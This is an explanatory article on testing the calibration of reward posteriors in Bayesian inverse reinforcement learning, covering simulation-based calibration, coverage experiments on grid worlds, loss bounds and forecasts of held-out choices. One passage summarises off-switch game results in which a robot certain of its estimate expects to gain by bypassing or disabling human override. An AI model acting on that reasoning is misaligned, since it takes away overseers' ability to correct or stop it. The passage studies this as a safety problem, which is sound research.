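# Testing the calibration of reward functions inferred from human behaviour

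## How a distribution over reward functions is inferred from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring someone's reward function from their behaviour. A reward function represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each situation and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Rudolf Kalman formulated essentially the inverse problem in 1964 as inverse optimal control, and Stuart Russell posed it under its current name in 1998 (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The Bayesian version produces a probability distribution over reward functions, which gives a degree of confidence in each one. Researchers can test whether that confidence is right, but the tests depend on how the distribution was inferred.

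### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which models someone acting step by step in a world that responds partly by chance. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for the next state, a reward function R(s,a) and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount rate makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

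Rewards connect to choices through the optimal Q-value, Q*(s,a). This is the total discounted reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q*(s′,a′)

The sum runs over possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. A turn onto a dull road may bring little reward but still have a high Q-value if it leads somewhere the person wants to be. The observer knows every part of this process except the reward function and, in some versions, the transition probabilities. The observer also sees a list of states and the action that the person, called the demonstrator, took in each.

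### From choices to a reward posterior

Early algorithms returned one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the Bayesian method in 2007 in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that a typical problem contains too little information to identify a single reward function. In their four-state example, a demonstrator keeps returning to one state. That state may be valuable in itself, but the best action there also leads to two other states, with probability 0.3 each, and a high reward in either would explain the behaviour just as well. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an everyday example in which someone shows a robot how to set a table by putting a vase in the middle. The vase may belong in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup.

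More demonstrations would remove some of the uncertainty about the reward function, but some would remain however many were collected, because different reward functions can predict the same choices. A single estimate shows neither kind of uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues observe that the large real-world applications, including route planning in Google Maps, have generally learned only a single estimate.

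Bayes' rule keeps all the candidates and reweights them. Writing D for the observed choices:

P(R|D) = P(D|R) P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the prior, P(D|R) is the likelihood (the probability of the observed choices if R were the true reward), and P(R|D) is the reward posterior. The likelihood needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule by which a reward function produces choices. The standard one is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)). Written out in full:

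P(a|s,R) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s,b))

The sum covers every action b that the person could have taken. The likelihood of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the observed choices. The full probability of the record also includes the world's transition probabilities, but these are the same for every reward function, so they cancel in the posterior. Practitioners approximate the posterior with sampling or variational algorithms because it can't be computed exactly for anything larger than a toy problem.

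The prior is an assumption about which reward functions the demonstrator might have, made before the observer sees any choices. Ramachandran and Amir proposed a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing about the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the reward range for tasks with a few goal states. The prior has more influence on the posterior when the observer has seen fewer choices. If the prior gives a reward function zero probability, no amount of data can change that.

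The rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the person chooses better options. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best action. For values in between, the odds of one action over another are exp(β × the difference in their Q-values), so the more value a mistake loses, the rarer it is. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, trace the model to work by R. Duncan Luce in 1959. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives other justifications, namely that the formula is the most random distribution that fits certain constraints drawn from observed behaviour, and that it describes an agent who must spend energy to find out which option is best. The paper still argues for richer models of human reasoning. Most work fixes β in advance, which is hard to do well. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference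 elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, instead put a prior on β and inferred it together with the reward.

Multiplying the probabilities together assumes that the choices are independent given the reward. Ramachandran and Amir justified this by supposing that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time and that the demonstrator is pursuing reward, not exploring. But people have habits. Laidlaw and Dragan describe someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. If the observer already knows the reward, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence, because it assumes past choices carry no information about the next one. If the observer is still learning the reward, the four trips count as four separate pieces of evidence that the person values something about route A, even though the last three may have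 been due to habit.

The assumption also fails when people are still learning which options are good. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated such people and an observer who assumed their choices were already near-optimal. For every learning rule tried, this observer gave the true reward a lower posterior density after five choices than an observer who modelled the learning did. For some rules the density was lower than under the prior, so watching the choices had left the observer worse informed.

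The Bayesian framework also works with models of human choice other than Boltzmann rationality. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention models that score whole trajectories, models in which people act rationally apart from occasional lapses, and explicit models of irrationality. Using any of these changes only the likelihood.

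### A worked example

A person chooses repeatedly between A and B. The options are alike except that A has one more unit of some feature, and each unit is worth θ to the person. Each choice ends the matter, so the Q-values are just the rewards, and only their difference counts: set B to 0 and A to θ. The observer takes β = 1 and gives equal prior probability to θ = 0, 1 and 2. Then

P(A|θ) = exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 1)

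Suppose the person chooses A three times out of four. If p is the probability of choosing A each time, the probability of that exact sequence of choices is p³(1 − p).

| θ | Prior | P(A given θ) | Probability of the four choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.081 | 0.33 |

The three choices of A favour a large θ, but the one choice of B is evidence against a large value, because a person with θ = 2 would choose B only 12% of the time. The observer has learned little from four choices. Reporting only the most probable value, θ = 1, would leave out the one-in-four chance that the person does not care about the feature.

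The sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula is easy to leave out by mistake. Its value changes from one reward function to the next, but the posterior that Ramachandran and Amir printed folds it into an overall constant. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called this form of the likelihood ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach, and later papers such as Brown and Niekum's *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) write the sum out. Without the sum, the weights on the three values become exp(3θ), and the posterior is roughly 0.002, 0.05 and 0.95. The choice of B no longer has any effect, and four ambiguous choices produce near certainty that θ = 2. The error is hard to spot because the three probabilities still add up to one.

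### What calibration means here

Suppose 3,000 people, 1,000 with each value of θ, each make four choices exactly as the model describes. On average, about 250 of those with θ = 0 will choose A exactly three times, as will 420 of those with θ = 1 and 326 of those with θ = 2. Among these 996 people, the values θ = 0, 1 and 2 occur in the proportions 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33. The correct posterior matches these proportions, so it is calibrated for this population. An observer who left the normalising sum out of the choice probabilities would be 95% confident that θ = 2 for all 996 people, and would be right about a third of the time.

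Testing a single member of the group could not have exposed the error, because one person has only one θ, which gives no frequency to compare with 0.42. If that person's θ happened to be 2, the faulty calculation would even look better than the correct one. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, explain that a single trial can mislead in the same way when testing Bayesian software in general. If the data simulated from one true value come out somewhat extreme, a correct program may return a posterior that misses that value, while a program with a bug that makes its posteriors far too wide will return one that contains it.

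Calibration is therefore a property of a method over many uses, and it holds relative to a population. If θ had been 0 for all 3,000 people, the same posterior would have been badly wrong for everyone who received it. Talts and colleagues add that good calibration over simulated cases gives no guarantee for any individual case. In their 2007 paper, Ramachandran and Amir plotted sampled rewards for two states of a 16-state problem beside the rewards that had generated the same behaviour, and judged the two sets of points very close. The result is encouraging, but it looks thin as a check of calibration because it covers only one problem.

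Both the reward posterior and the forecasts of people's future choices can be calibrated, and the two are easily confused. The test for the reward posterior is coverage, which is how often intervals stated to contain the true reward with, say, 90% probability do contain it. In the example, the values 1 and 2 together have posterior probability 0.75, and the true θ is 1 or 2 for about three-quarters of the 996 people. A posterior predictive forecast is the probability of a future choice, averaged over the reward posterior. Choice calibration is agreement between these forecasts and how often people make those choices. When the forecast for A is 70%, people should choose A about 70% of the time.

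Coverage requires the true reward, which nobody can look up for a real person, whereas choice calibration requires only more choices from the same people, held back while the observer infers the reward. Even in the simplest case, the result of a choice calibration test doesn't establish whether coverage is good. An observer who doubles β and halves every candidate θ will issue exactly the same forecasts as before, but every reward will be off by a factor of two. Conversely, a sound posterior over θ yields poor forecasts if people become more careless than the assumed β allows.

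The two measures gave different results in simulations by Bajgar and colleagues, who knew the true rewards and tested an earlier approximation method, AVRIL, on 100 randomly generated grid worlds. AVRIL's 90% intervals for the reward contained the true value in 52% of states. Its intervals for the demonstrator's action probabilities contained the true value 73% of the time. This second test is closely related to choice calibration, but it requires the true action probabilities, which are known only in simulation. Both figures are poor, but someone who saw only the second would have underestimated how bad the reward posterior was.

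### When the spread of the posterior matters

The width of the posterior sometimes makes no practical difference. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when a system must act in the same decision process, it minimises expected loss by following the best policy for the average reward function. In the example, the average θ is about 1.08, so a system choosing on the person's behalf would take A, and would do the same under a much narrower or wider posterior with that average.

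The result stops applying once the system can learn more about the reward, or gives more weight to bad outcomes than to average ones. Brown and Niekum imagine a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. The robot uses the posterior to bound how far its policy might fall short, and requests more demonstrations if the bound is too high. Brown and colleagues built a similar system, which stops requesting demonstrations when its estimated risk drops below a threshold. If the posterior is too narrow, such a system will stop too early.

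Deference to people depends on the spread as well. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a robot that is considering an action of uncertain value U to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or presses the off switch. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never the worse option, since the human will block exactly the harmful actions. A human who sometimes errs makes waiting costly. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

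Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. As σ shrinks towards zero, the first term vanishes and the second remains, so a robot that is certain expects to do better by bypassing the human. A later paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), likewise proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

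Inflating a robot's uncertainty to be safe makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's variance in a version of the off-switch game where it first receives a noisy signal of the human's preference. The robot produced the most value for the human when its variance equalled that of the true Bayesian posterior. A larger variance made it more willing to wait but reduced that value, and the reduction was steeper when there were more possible actions. Their model treats the off switch as the robot's only further source of information, and they left the effects of a wrong model of the human to future work.

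## Simulated people with known rewards

A simulated person is a program that uses a behavioural model to turn a reward function, set by a researcher, into choices. The researcher gives these choices to an inference method, then compares the resulting reward posterior with the original reward function. Calibration is a property of a method over many uses, so the researcher needs many simulated people.

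### Simulation-based calibration

Talts and colleagues developed a general procedure for checking Bayesian software in this way, which they call simulation-based calibration. Applied to rewards, it has five steps:

1. Draw a reward function R from the prior.
2. Simulate a person with that reward, who makes choices D according to the behavioural model.
3. Run the inference method on D and draw L reward functions from the posterior it returns.
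4. Pick a number that any reward function determines, such as the reward of one particular state. Count how many of the L draws give a smaller number than the true reward does. This count is the rank, and it lies between 0 and L.
5. Repeat with a new reward each time, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the inference is correct, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. Steps 1 and 2 produce the pair (R, D) with probability P(R)P(D|R), which by Bayes' rule equals P(D)P(R|D). So among simulated people who make the choices D, the true rewards follow the correct posterior, P(R|D). Step 3 draws L more reward functions from that posterior. Given D, the true reward and the L draws are therefore L + 1 independent draws from one distribution, which makes them exchangeable. When the researcher sorts their L + 1 numbers, the true reward's number is equally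 likely to land in any position, so each rank has probability 1/(L + 1).

Talts and colleagues prove the same result by direct calculation. Let p be the share of the posterior that lies below the true value. Each draw then falls below the true value with probability p, which gives the rank a binomial distribution. Since p itself is uniform between 0 and 1,

P(rank = r) = ∫ [L! / (r!(L − r)!)] pʳ(1 − p)ᴸ⁻ʳ dp = 1/(L + 1)

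where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Ties need some care. In the earlier example of a person choosing between A and B, θ can only be 0, 1 or 2, so the true value and a draw will often be equal, and the researcher has to break such ties at random.

The procedure can also detect an error in that example. With one draw per person (L = 1), the true θ should rank above the draw half the time. If the observer leaves the normalising sum out of the choice probabilities, the true θ ranks above the draw only about 20% of the time, averaged over every possible record of four choices, because the faulty draws are usually too high.

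Different problems give the histogram different shapes. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value often falls outside all the draws, and the ranks pile up at 0 and L in a U shape. If they are too wide, the true value tends to sit in the middle of the draws, which produces a hump. A slope means the draws are biased in the opposite direction to the ranks, since draws that are too high give the true value a low rank. Spikes at the two ends can also appear when the posteriors are not too narrow, because many samplers produce each draw by modifying the one before, so neighbouring draws are similar and cluster on one side of the true value. Talts and colleagues recommend keeping draws only at regular intervals, chosen according to how strongly the draws are correlated. If the spikes remain after that, the sampler is probably not exploring the whole posterior.

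Small errors are easy to miss. In most of their examples, Talts and colleagues used 100 draws for each of 10,000 simulated data sets, and they suggest about 20 data sets per bar of the histogram when computing time is short. The methods that infer rewards in large problems use variational inference, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. In one of Talts and colleagues' examples, the variational method built into Stan, a widely used statistics program, gave badly wrong answers for the slope of an ordinary linear regression.

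Inference has to be run in full for every simulated person, which can be slow. PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's original algorithm, solves the whole decision problem for each reward function it proposes. In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues introduced a faster sampler, ValueWalk, which proposes Q-values instead and computes the reward from them in one step by rearranging the Bellman equation. In a problem with 144 states, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds per effectively independent draw and ValueWalk took 0.77. Generating 100 such draws for each of 1,000 simulated people would therefore take about 285 days with PolicyWalk and 21 hours with ValueWalk, although the runs are independent and can be spread over many machines.

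### Ignoring the choices also passes

A method can be perfectly calibrated without learning anything from the choices. Suppose it ignores them and always returns the prior. Step 1 draws the true reward from the prior, and step 3 draws L more reward functions from the same prior. These are again L + 1 independent draws from one distribution, so the true reward is equally likely to take any position and the histogram is flat. The method's 90% intervals also contain the true reward 90% of the time.

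The same is true of a method that correctly uses only part of the evidence. If it computes the correct posterior from one demonstration out of five, the original argument applies with D standing for that one demonstration.

One remedy is to rank the reward functions by a number that depends on the choices as well as the reward, such as the likelihood P(D|R). The exchangeability argument still holds because D is the same for all L + 1 reward functions. But a method that returns the prior will now fail, since the true reward usually explains the person's choices better than an unrelated reward does. In the four-choice example with one draw, the true θ would have the higher likelihood half the time if the draw came from a correct posterior. When the draw comes from the prior, the true θ has the higher likelihood about 65% of the time.

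Another remedy is to report coverage together with a measure of how much the method learned, such as the width of its intervals or the probability density that the posterior places on the true reward.

### Which numbers to rank

Choices don't determine every feature of a reward function. In a decision process that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward changes all the Q-values equally, so the Boltzmann probabilities don't change. An observer who doesn't know β also can't learn the scale of the rewards, as the earlier example of doubling β and halving θ showed.

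The ranks are uniform even for a number that the choices give no information about, because the true values and the draws then both follow the prior. Ranking the raw reward of a state is therefore valid, but the test may be weak. Much of the variation in that reward can come from the unknown constant, which can hide an error in the part that can be inferred from the choices.

It is better to rank numbers that don't depend on the constant or the scale. The difference between the rewards of two states removes the constant, and the ratio of two such differences removes the scale as well. β times the gap between two actions' Q-values is also suitable, since this product sets the odds of one action against the other. For policies there is a measure from Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

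normalised loss = (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^rand)

V* is the expected total reward of the best policy, V^π is that of the policy being tested, and V^rand is that of choosing actions at random. A constant added to the reward cancels in each difference, and the reward's scale cancels in the ratio. A normalised loss of 0.3 means that the policy's expected total reward is below the best policy's by 30% of the gap between the best policy and random actions.

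Whatever number the researcher chooses, the same formula has to apply to the true reward and to every draw. If the researcher shifts and stretches each draw to fit the true reward as closely as possible before ranking, the draws are no longer exchangeable with the true reward, because it has a special role in the calculation.

Each histogram tests only one number, so a posterior can have the right spread for every state and still get the relations between states wrong. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with a 3×3 grid world, where an agent moves from square to square. The demonstrator heads for a square where the episode ends. That square may have a positive reward, or a mildly negative one if the demonstrator is escaping worse squares. In the correct posterior, its reward can be negative only when other rewards are negative too. Ranking the difference between its reward and a neighbour's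 would test part of this relation. The example also shows that adding a constant to every reward matters when episodes can end, because it makes continuing more or less attractive.

### A coverage test on 100 grid worlds

Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 experiment, which found that AVRIL had poor coverage, also included two other methods, ValueWalk and QVIRL. Measuring the coverage of central 90% intervals is a coarser version of the rank test, since such an interval contains the true reward when the true reward's rank falls in the middle 90% of possible ranks.

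ValueWalk served as the reference, because with enough computing time it draws from the correct posterior. The other two methods are variational. AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) trains one neural network to output a mean and variance for the reward in each state and another to output a single estimate of the Q-values. QVIRL, the new method, represents uncertainty about the Q-values with a joint normal distribution, including their correlations. It fits this distribution to the choices while keeping it close to the prior, then converts the Q-values into rewards through the Bellman equation. The maximum in that equation is not normally distributed, so QVIRL uses a 1961 method to approximate it with a normal distribution of matching mean and variance.

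The researchers generated 100 random 8×8 grid worlds. They drew each state's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1, and each action had an unintended result with probability 0.1. In each world they simulated five demonstrations of at most five steps by a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 2, and they gave the methods this value of β. They also helped AVRIL by adapting it to use the known transition probabilities and by tuning its main setting on ten extra worlds to match ValueWalk as closely as possible.

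| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| True action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance of reward posterior from ValueWalk's | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance of action forecasts from ValueWalk's | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

QVIRL's coverage is almost exactly right. ValueWalk's 88.8% is about three standard errors below 90%, more than one would expect from chance. This may be because the simulation departs slightly from the assumptions of the inference. Bajgar and colleagues made the 10% of states with the highest rewards terminal, but their prior treats every state alike, so it appears not to reflect the fact that terminal states are likely to have high rewards.

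The log densities show that these demonstrations contain little information about the rewards. The rewards seem to have a standard deviation of 3, and the log densities seem to be averages per state. If so, an observer who ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would score −½ ln(2πe × 9), or about −2.52, with perfect coverage. ValueWalk and QVIRL do only slightly better, and AVRIL does much worse. The demonstrations visit at most 25 of the 64 states, so much of the 90% coverage probably comes from states where the posterior is close to the prior. Measuring coverage only in the visited states would be a harder test.

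In the last two rows of the table, AVRIL's reward posterior is more than three times as far from the reference as QVIRL's, but its forecasts of the demonstrator's actions are only a little further away. Turning AVRIL's forecasts into ValueWalk's would mean moving 25% of the probability to other actions, compared with 21% for QVIRL's.

Bajgar and colleagues also measured how well the methods predicted held-out choices, using the logarithm of the probability given to the action that the demonstrator took. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0. They give no such figures for the grid worlds. In simulations of a moon landing and of highway driving, QVIRL scored well after a single demonstration, while the other methods at first fitted their few demonstrations too closely and caught up as they received more. For two Atari games, where the demonstrators were trained neural networks with Boltzmann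 noise added, the scores were:

| | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| QVIRL | −2.09 | −5.19 |
| AVRIL | −8.79 | −18.62 |
| IQ-Learn (single estimate of Q-values) | −12.43 | −8.99 |
| Behaviour cloning (copies actions, infers no reward) | −14.81 | −18.67 |

QVIRL is clearly the best of the four, partly because it averages over its uncertainty while the others score a single estimate. But all four score poorly. If the scores are averages per action, as they appear to be, giving equal probability to the six actions that each game normally uses would have scored −1.79, better than any of the methods. The good coverage in small grid worlds therefore may not carry over to games played from raw pixels, where nobody has a reference posterior to compare with.

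### Why AVRIL is overconfident

Bajgar and colleagues trace AVRIL's narrow posteriors to its single estimate of the Q-values. Once the Q-values are known, the Bellman equation determines the reward exactly. AVRIL ties its reward distribution to the one set of Q-values it has learned, so the distribution can't reflect the many other sets that would explain the demonstrations equally well.

A setting called λ controls how tight this tie is. In a 3×3 grid world with a prior standard deviation of 66, the researchers ran AVRIL with λ = 0.2. Its posterior standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, when it should have been between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, the standard deviation was under 0.001 in eight states. With λ = 0.1, the posterior was close to the prior, so this version might well pass a coverage test without having learned much about the reward. AVRIL's value estimates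 at λ = 0.2 stayed close to zero throughout, although the goal was worth 100, but they still predicted actions consistent with the demonstrations.

In their 2024 paper, Bajgar and colleagues found a related symptom in three standard control tasks. As they supplied more demonstrations, ValueWalk's predictions of held-out actions became more accurate and more confident, as one would expect of a Bayesian method. AVRIL's predictions tended to become less confident, and their accuracy improved consistently in only one task, a moon landing. In that task, AVRIL's average log probability started at about −10, equivalent to giving the demonstrator's action a probability of about 1 in 20,000 when only four actions were available.

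Both evaluations come from researchers proposing a competitor to AVRIL. The explanation is still convincing, because it follows from how AVRIL works and the experiments with λ support it.

Overconfidence also led to worse results in the 2026 experiments. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, policies based on the average reward scored 75 with ValueWalk, 71 with QVIRL and −22 with AVRIL. When the methods could choose where to request further demonstrations, AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 of 30 requests.

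QVIRL seems to represent the extremes of the posterior less accurately than its centre, a weakness that its coverage figures don't reveal. Bajgar and colleagues built cautious policies that maximise the average return over the worst 10% of cases in the posterior. Under ValueWalk's posterior, the cautious policy from QVIRL scored 50 on this measure, compared with 62 for the one from ValueWalk. A 90% interval can have the right coverage even if the distribution beyond its ends is wrong, and the extremes matter most to anyone who wants a guarantee against bad outcomes.

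### Bounds on how much a policy could lose

The hospital robot in the earlier example has to bound its policy loss. Under a reward function R, the loss is

loss(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R)

The loss of the robot's policy π under a reward function R is the expected total reward of the best policy for R minus that of π. The true R is unknown, but the posterior over R implies a distribution over the loss. Brown and Niekum use this distribution to put an upper bound on the loss. They draw N reward functions from the posterior, find the best policy for each, compute the loss of π under each, and sort the N losses in increasing order. The bound is the α-value-at-risk, a measure borrowed from finance, which is the loss that a fraction α of the posterior lies below. With α = 0.95, the robot's loss should exceed the bound only 5% of the time.

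The simplest estimate is the value 95% of the way up the sorted list, but with a finite number of draws this may be too low by chance. Brown and Niekum therefore go slightly further up, to position

k = Nα + 1.645 √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½

rounded up, which gives 95% confidence that the bound is at least as large as the true value-at-risk. Their sampling settings leave about 495 draws. For α = 0.95, the simple estimate would be the 471st smallest loss and theirs is the 478th. They also require the absolute values of the reward weights to add up to 1, since otherwise doubling every reward would double the loss without changing anyone's behaviour.

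Such a bound is a coverage claim with only an upper limit. If the simulated people follow the model, the true loss is exchangeable with the 495 sampled losses, so it should be no larger than the 478th smallest of them in 478 out of 496 cases, or 96.4%.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound in 200 random 9×9 grid worlds with known rewards, using a policy from an older learning algorithm. The 0.95 bound held in 98% of cases on average, and the 0.99 bound held in all of them. They also measured tightness, because a bound that is far too high would always hold. The 0.95 bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. An earlier bound that doesn't use the posterior averaged 143, 64 and 48 respectively, and it would have taken 23,146 demonstrations to bring it down to 0.94.

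In a driving simulation, the researchers gave the system one demonstration of driving without collisions and had it rank three ready-made policies. Its bounds on the loss were 0.85 for a policy that avoided other cars, 1.09 for one that ignored them and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound that considered every possible reward function, however implausible, ranked the safe policy last. The demonstrator had changed lanes at random while the safe policy preferred the right-hand lane, and the worst-case bound included reward functions under which this difference mattered more than collisions.

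### Deciding when demonstrations suffice

Trinh and colleagues use the same kind of bound as a stopping rule. The robot recomputes the 0.95 bound on its normalised loss after each demonstration and stops once the bound falls below a threshold set by the user. If the posterior is correct, checking after every demonstration does not invalidate the bound. Whenever the robot stops, the posterior probability that the loss is below the threshold is at least 95%, so averaged over people drawn from the prior, the loss will be below the threshold at least 95% of the time. This guarantee no longer holds if the posterior is overconfident.

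They compared the bound-based rule with two simpler ones in four simulated tasks. One stopped when the learned policy had stayed the same for several demonstrations, and the other stopped when the policy matched every demonstration in a held-out set. In the two tasks with separate, countable states, the bound-based rule gave almost no false or missed declarations and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. Across the tasks, it was significantly more accurate than waiting for the policy to settle, but not significantly more accurate than the held-out rule, so its main advantage over the held-out rule is that it needs fewer demonstrations.

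Trinh and colleagues also ran a study with 11 people, who taught the robot in a grid world and a driving task. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot needed demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid world and 25% in the driving task, compared with 45% to 69% under the other rules. Participants gave the policies learned with this threshold higher average ratings, but the differences were not statistically significant. The robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from these people than from the simulated demonstrators. The researchers suggest that people choose informative examples, whereas their simulation picked states at random. If so, the participants departed from the model in a helpful way, because the likelihood treats the choice of where to demonstrate as uninformative.

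A stopping rule of this kind might in principle never be satisfied. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it will be if the robot chooses its requests well. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and here it means that the posterior probability of a loss below ε is at least 1 − δ. They show that until the robot has such a policy, there is always some state where one more demonstration would yield at least a fixed amount of information on average. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the process must end, and the expected number of demonstrations is at most

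4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / [δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²]

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and h measures the initial uncertainty about which actions are good enough. The result proves that the process ends, but it is not a useful estimate of how long it takes. With 64 states, five actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is about 15 trillion demonstrations. In one of the paper's experiments, on a 10×10 grid world with a fairly reliable demonstrator, a variant of the method met the criterion within 50 requests.

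### When the simulated person obeys the model

Simulation-based calibration draws each reward from the observer's own prior and each choice from the observer's own behavioural model. QVIRL's coverage test gave every method the β used to generate the demonstrations, and the PAC guarantee assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a known β. Good results under these conditions show that a program computes the intended posterior, but they are no evidence that the model describes people. An observer who assumes β = 1 will get the same flat histogram whether real people have β = 1 or β = 0.2, or act on habits that no value of β describes.

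The tests of policy-loss bounds relax this assumption slightly. Brown and Niekum mostly used demonstrators who always took the best action, which is close to a Boltzmann model with a very large β, and set β to 100. They also tried demonstrators who took a random action 20% of the time. These don't fit the Boltzmann model at any β, because a random mistake is as likely to be disastrous as trivial. The bounds remained reliable for β above 1 and up to 10, but often fell below the true loss at β = 50. Trinh and colleagues found that their rule made false declarations of sufficiency less than 5% of the time until around 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

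A researcher can also deliberately make the simulation differ from the model. Talts and colleagues did this with a linear regression, drawing the true slopes from a prior ten times as wide as the one used for inference. The histogram was U-shaped, even though the computation was accurate. The same approach works for simulated people with a known bias, but it tests only the differences that someone has thought to simulate.

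The problem is common to every field that uses a simulator to infer hidden quantities. In *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026) explain that a mismatch between simulator and reality can make posteriors biased or overconfident. This can happen even when some setting of the simulator reproduces the real data, so a good fit to someone's choices doesn't show that the inferred reward is right. They correct the posterior using a small set of real observations for which the hidden quantity is known. Such data are hard to get for rewards. An experimenter can assign people a reward function or ask them to write one down, as Trinh and colleagues did, but people don't follow it perfectly. In that study, 14% of grid-world demonstrations and 8% of driving demonstrations were suboptimal for the reward the participant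 was supposed to pursue.

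## Turning the reward posterior into forecasts of held-out choices

Real people's true reward functions are unknown, so a researcher can test forecasts of their held-out choices instead of coverage. In *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026) discuss a related check, in which new data are simulated from a posterior and compared with the real data. They call it one of the few diagnostics that can detect a simulator that misdescribes reality, though a failure doesn't show whether the simulator or the inference is at fault. Comparing the simulations with the same data that produced the posterior favours the model, and holding choices out avoids this bias.

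### The posterior predictive forecast

The forecast averages the choice probability over the reward posterior:

P(a|s,D) = Σ P(a|s,R) P(R|D)

The sum runs over the candidate reward functions. In the running example, a person has chosen A three times out of four, and the posterior probabilities of θ = 0, 1 and 2 are 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33. The forecast that the person will choose A next is

0.25 × 0.50 + 0.42 × 0.73 + 0.33 × 0.88 = 0.72

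This forecast is calibrated for the population described earlier. Among the 996 people with this record, about 72% would choose A next.

A common shortcut is to pick one reward function and forecast as if it were true. Brown and colleagues, for instance, mention extracting either the most probable reward function or the average one from their posterior samples. Here the most probable value, θ = 1, gives a forecast of 0.73, and the average, 1.08, gives 0.75. Both are close to the full posterior's 0.72, but the gap grows when the options differ more in the feature. Suppose the next choice is between B and an option with three more units of the feature. The full posterior gives B a probability of 15%, while the shortcuts give it 5% and 4%. Almost all of the 15% comes from the possibility that the person doesn't care about the feature, which both shortcuts discard.

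With a sampled posterior, the researcher forecasts a new choice by averaging its probability across the sampled reward functions. ValueWalk's samples already include Q-values for the environment where the demonstrations took place, so forecasts there need almost no further computation. In a different environment, the researcher has to solve the decision problem again for every sampled reward function.

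### One choice cannot show the spread

This person chooses A with probability p. The observer is unsure of θ, and therefore of p, and forecasts the next choice using the posterior mean of p, written p̄. Because the next choice is either A or B, p̄ fully specifies the forecast. Two posteriors with the same p̄ give the same forecast, so they receive the same score under any scoring rule, whatever the person chooses.

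An observer who is certain that θ = 0.95 forecasts A with probability 0.72, the same forecast as an observer with the correct posterior. The certainty is false, since a quarter of the people with this record don't care about the feature at all. But single forecasts of this choice can't reveal the error, however many are checked, and a choice calibration diagram would look perfect for both observers.

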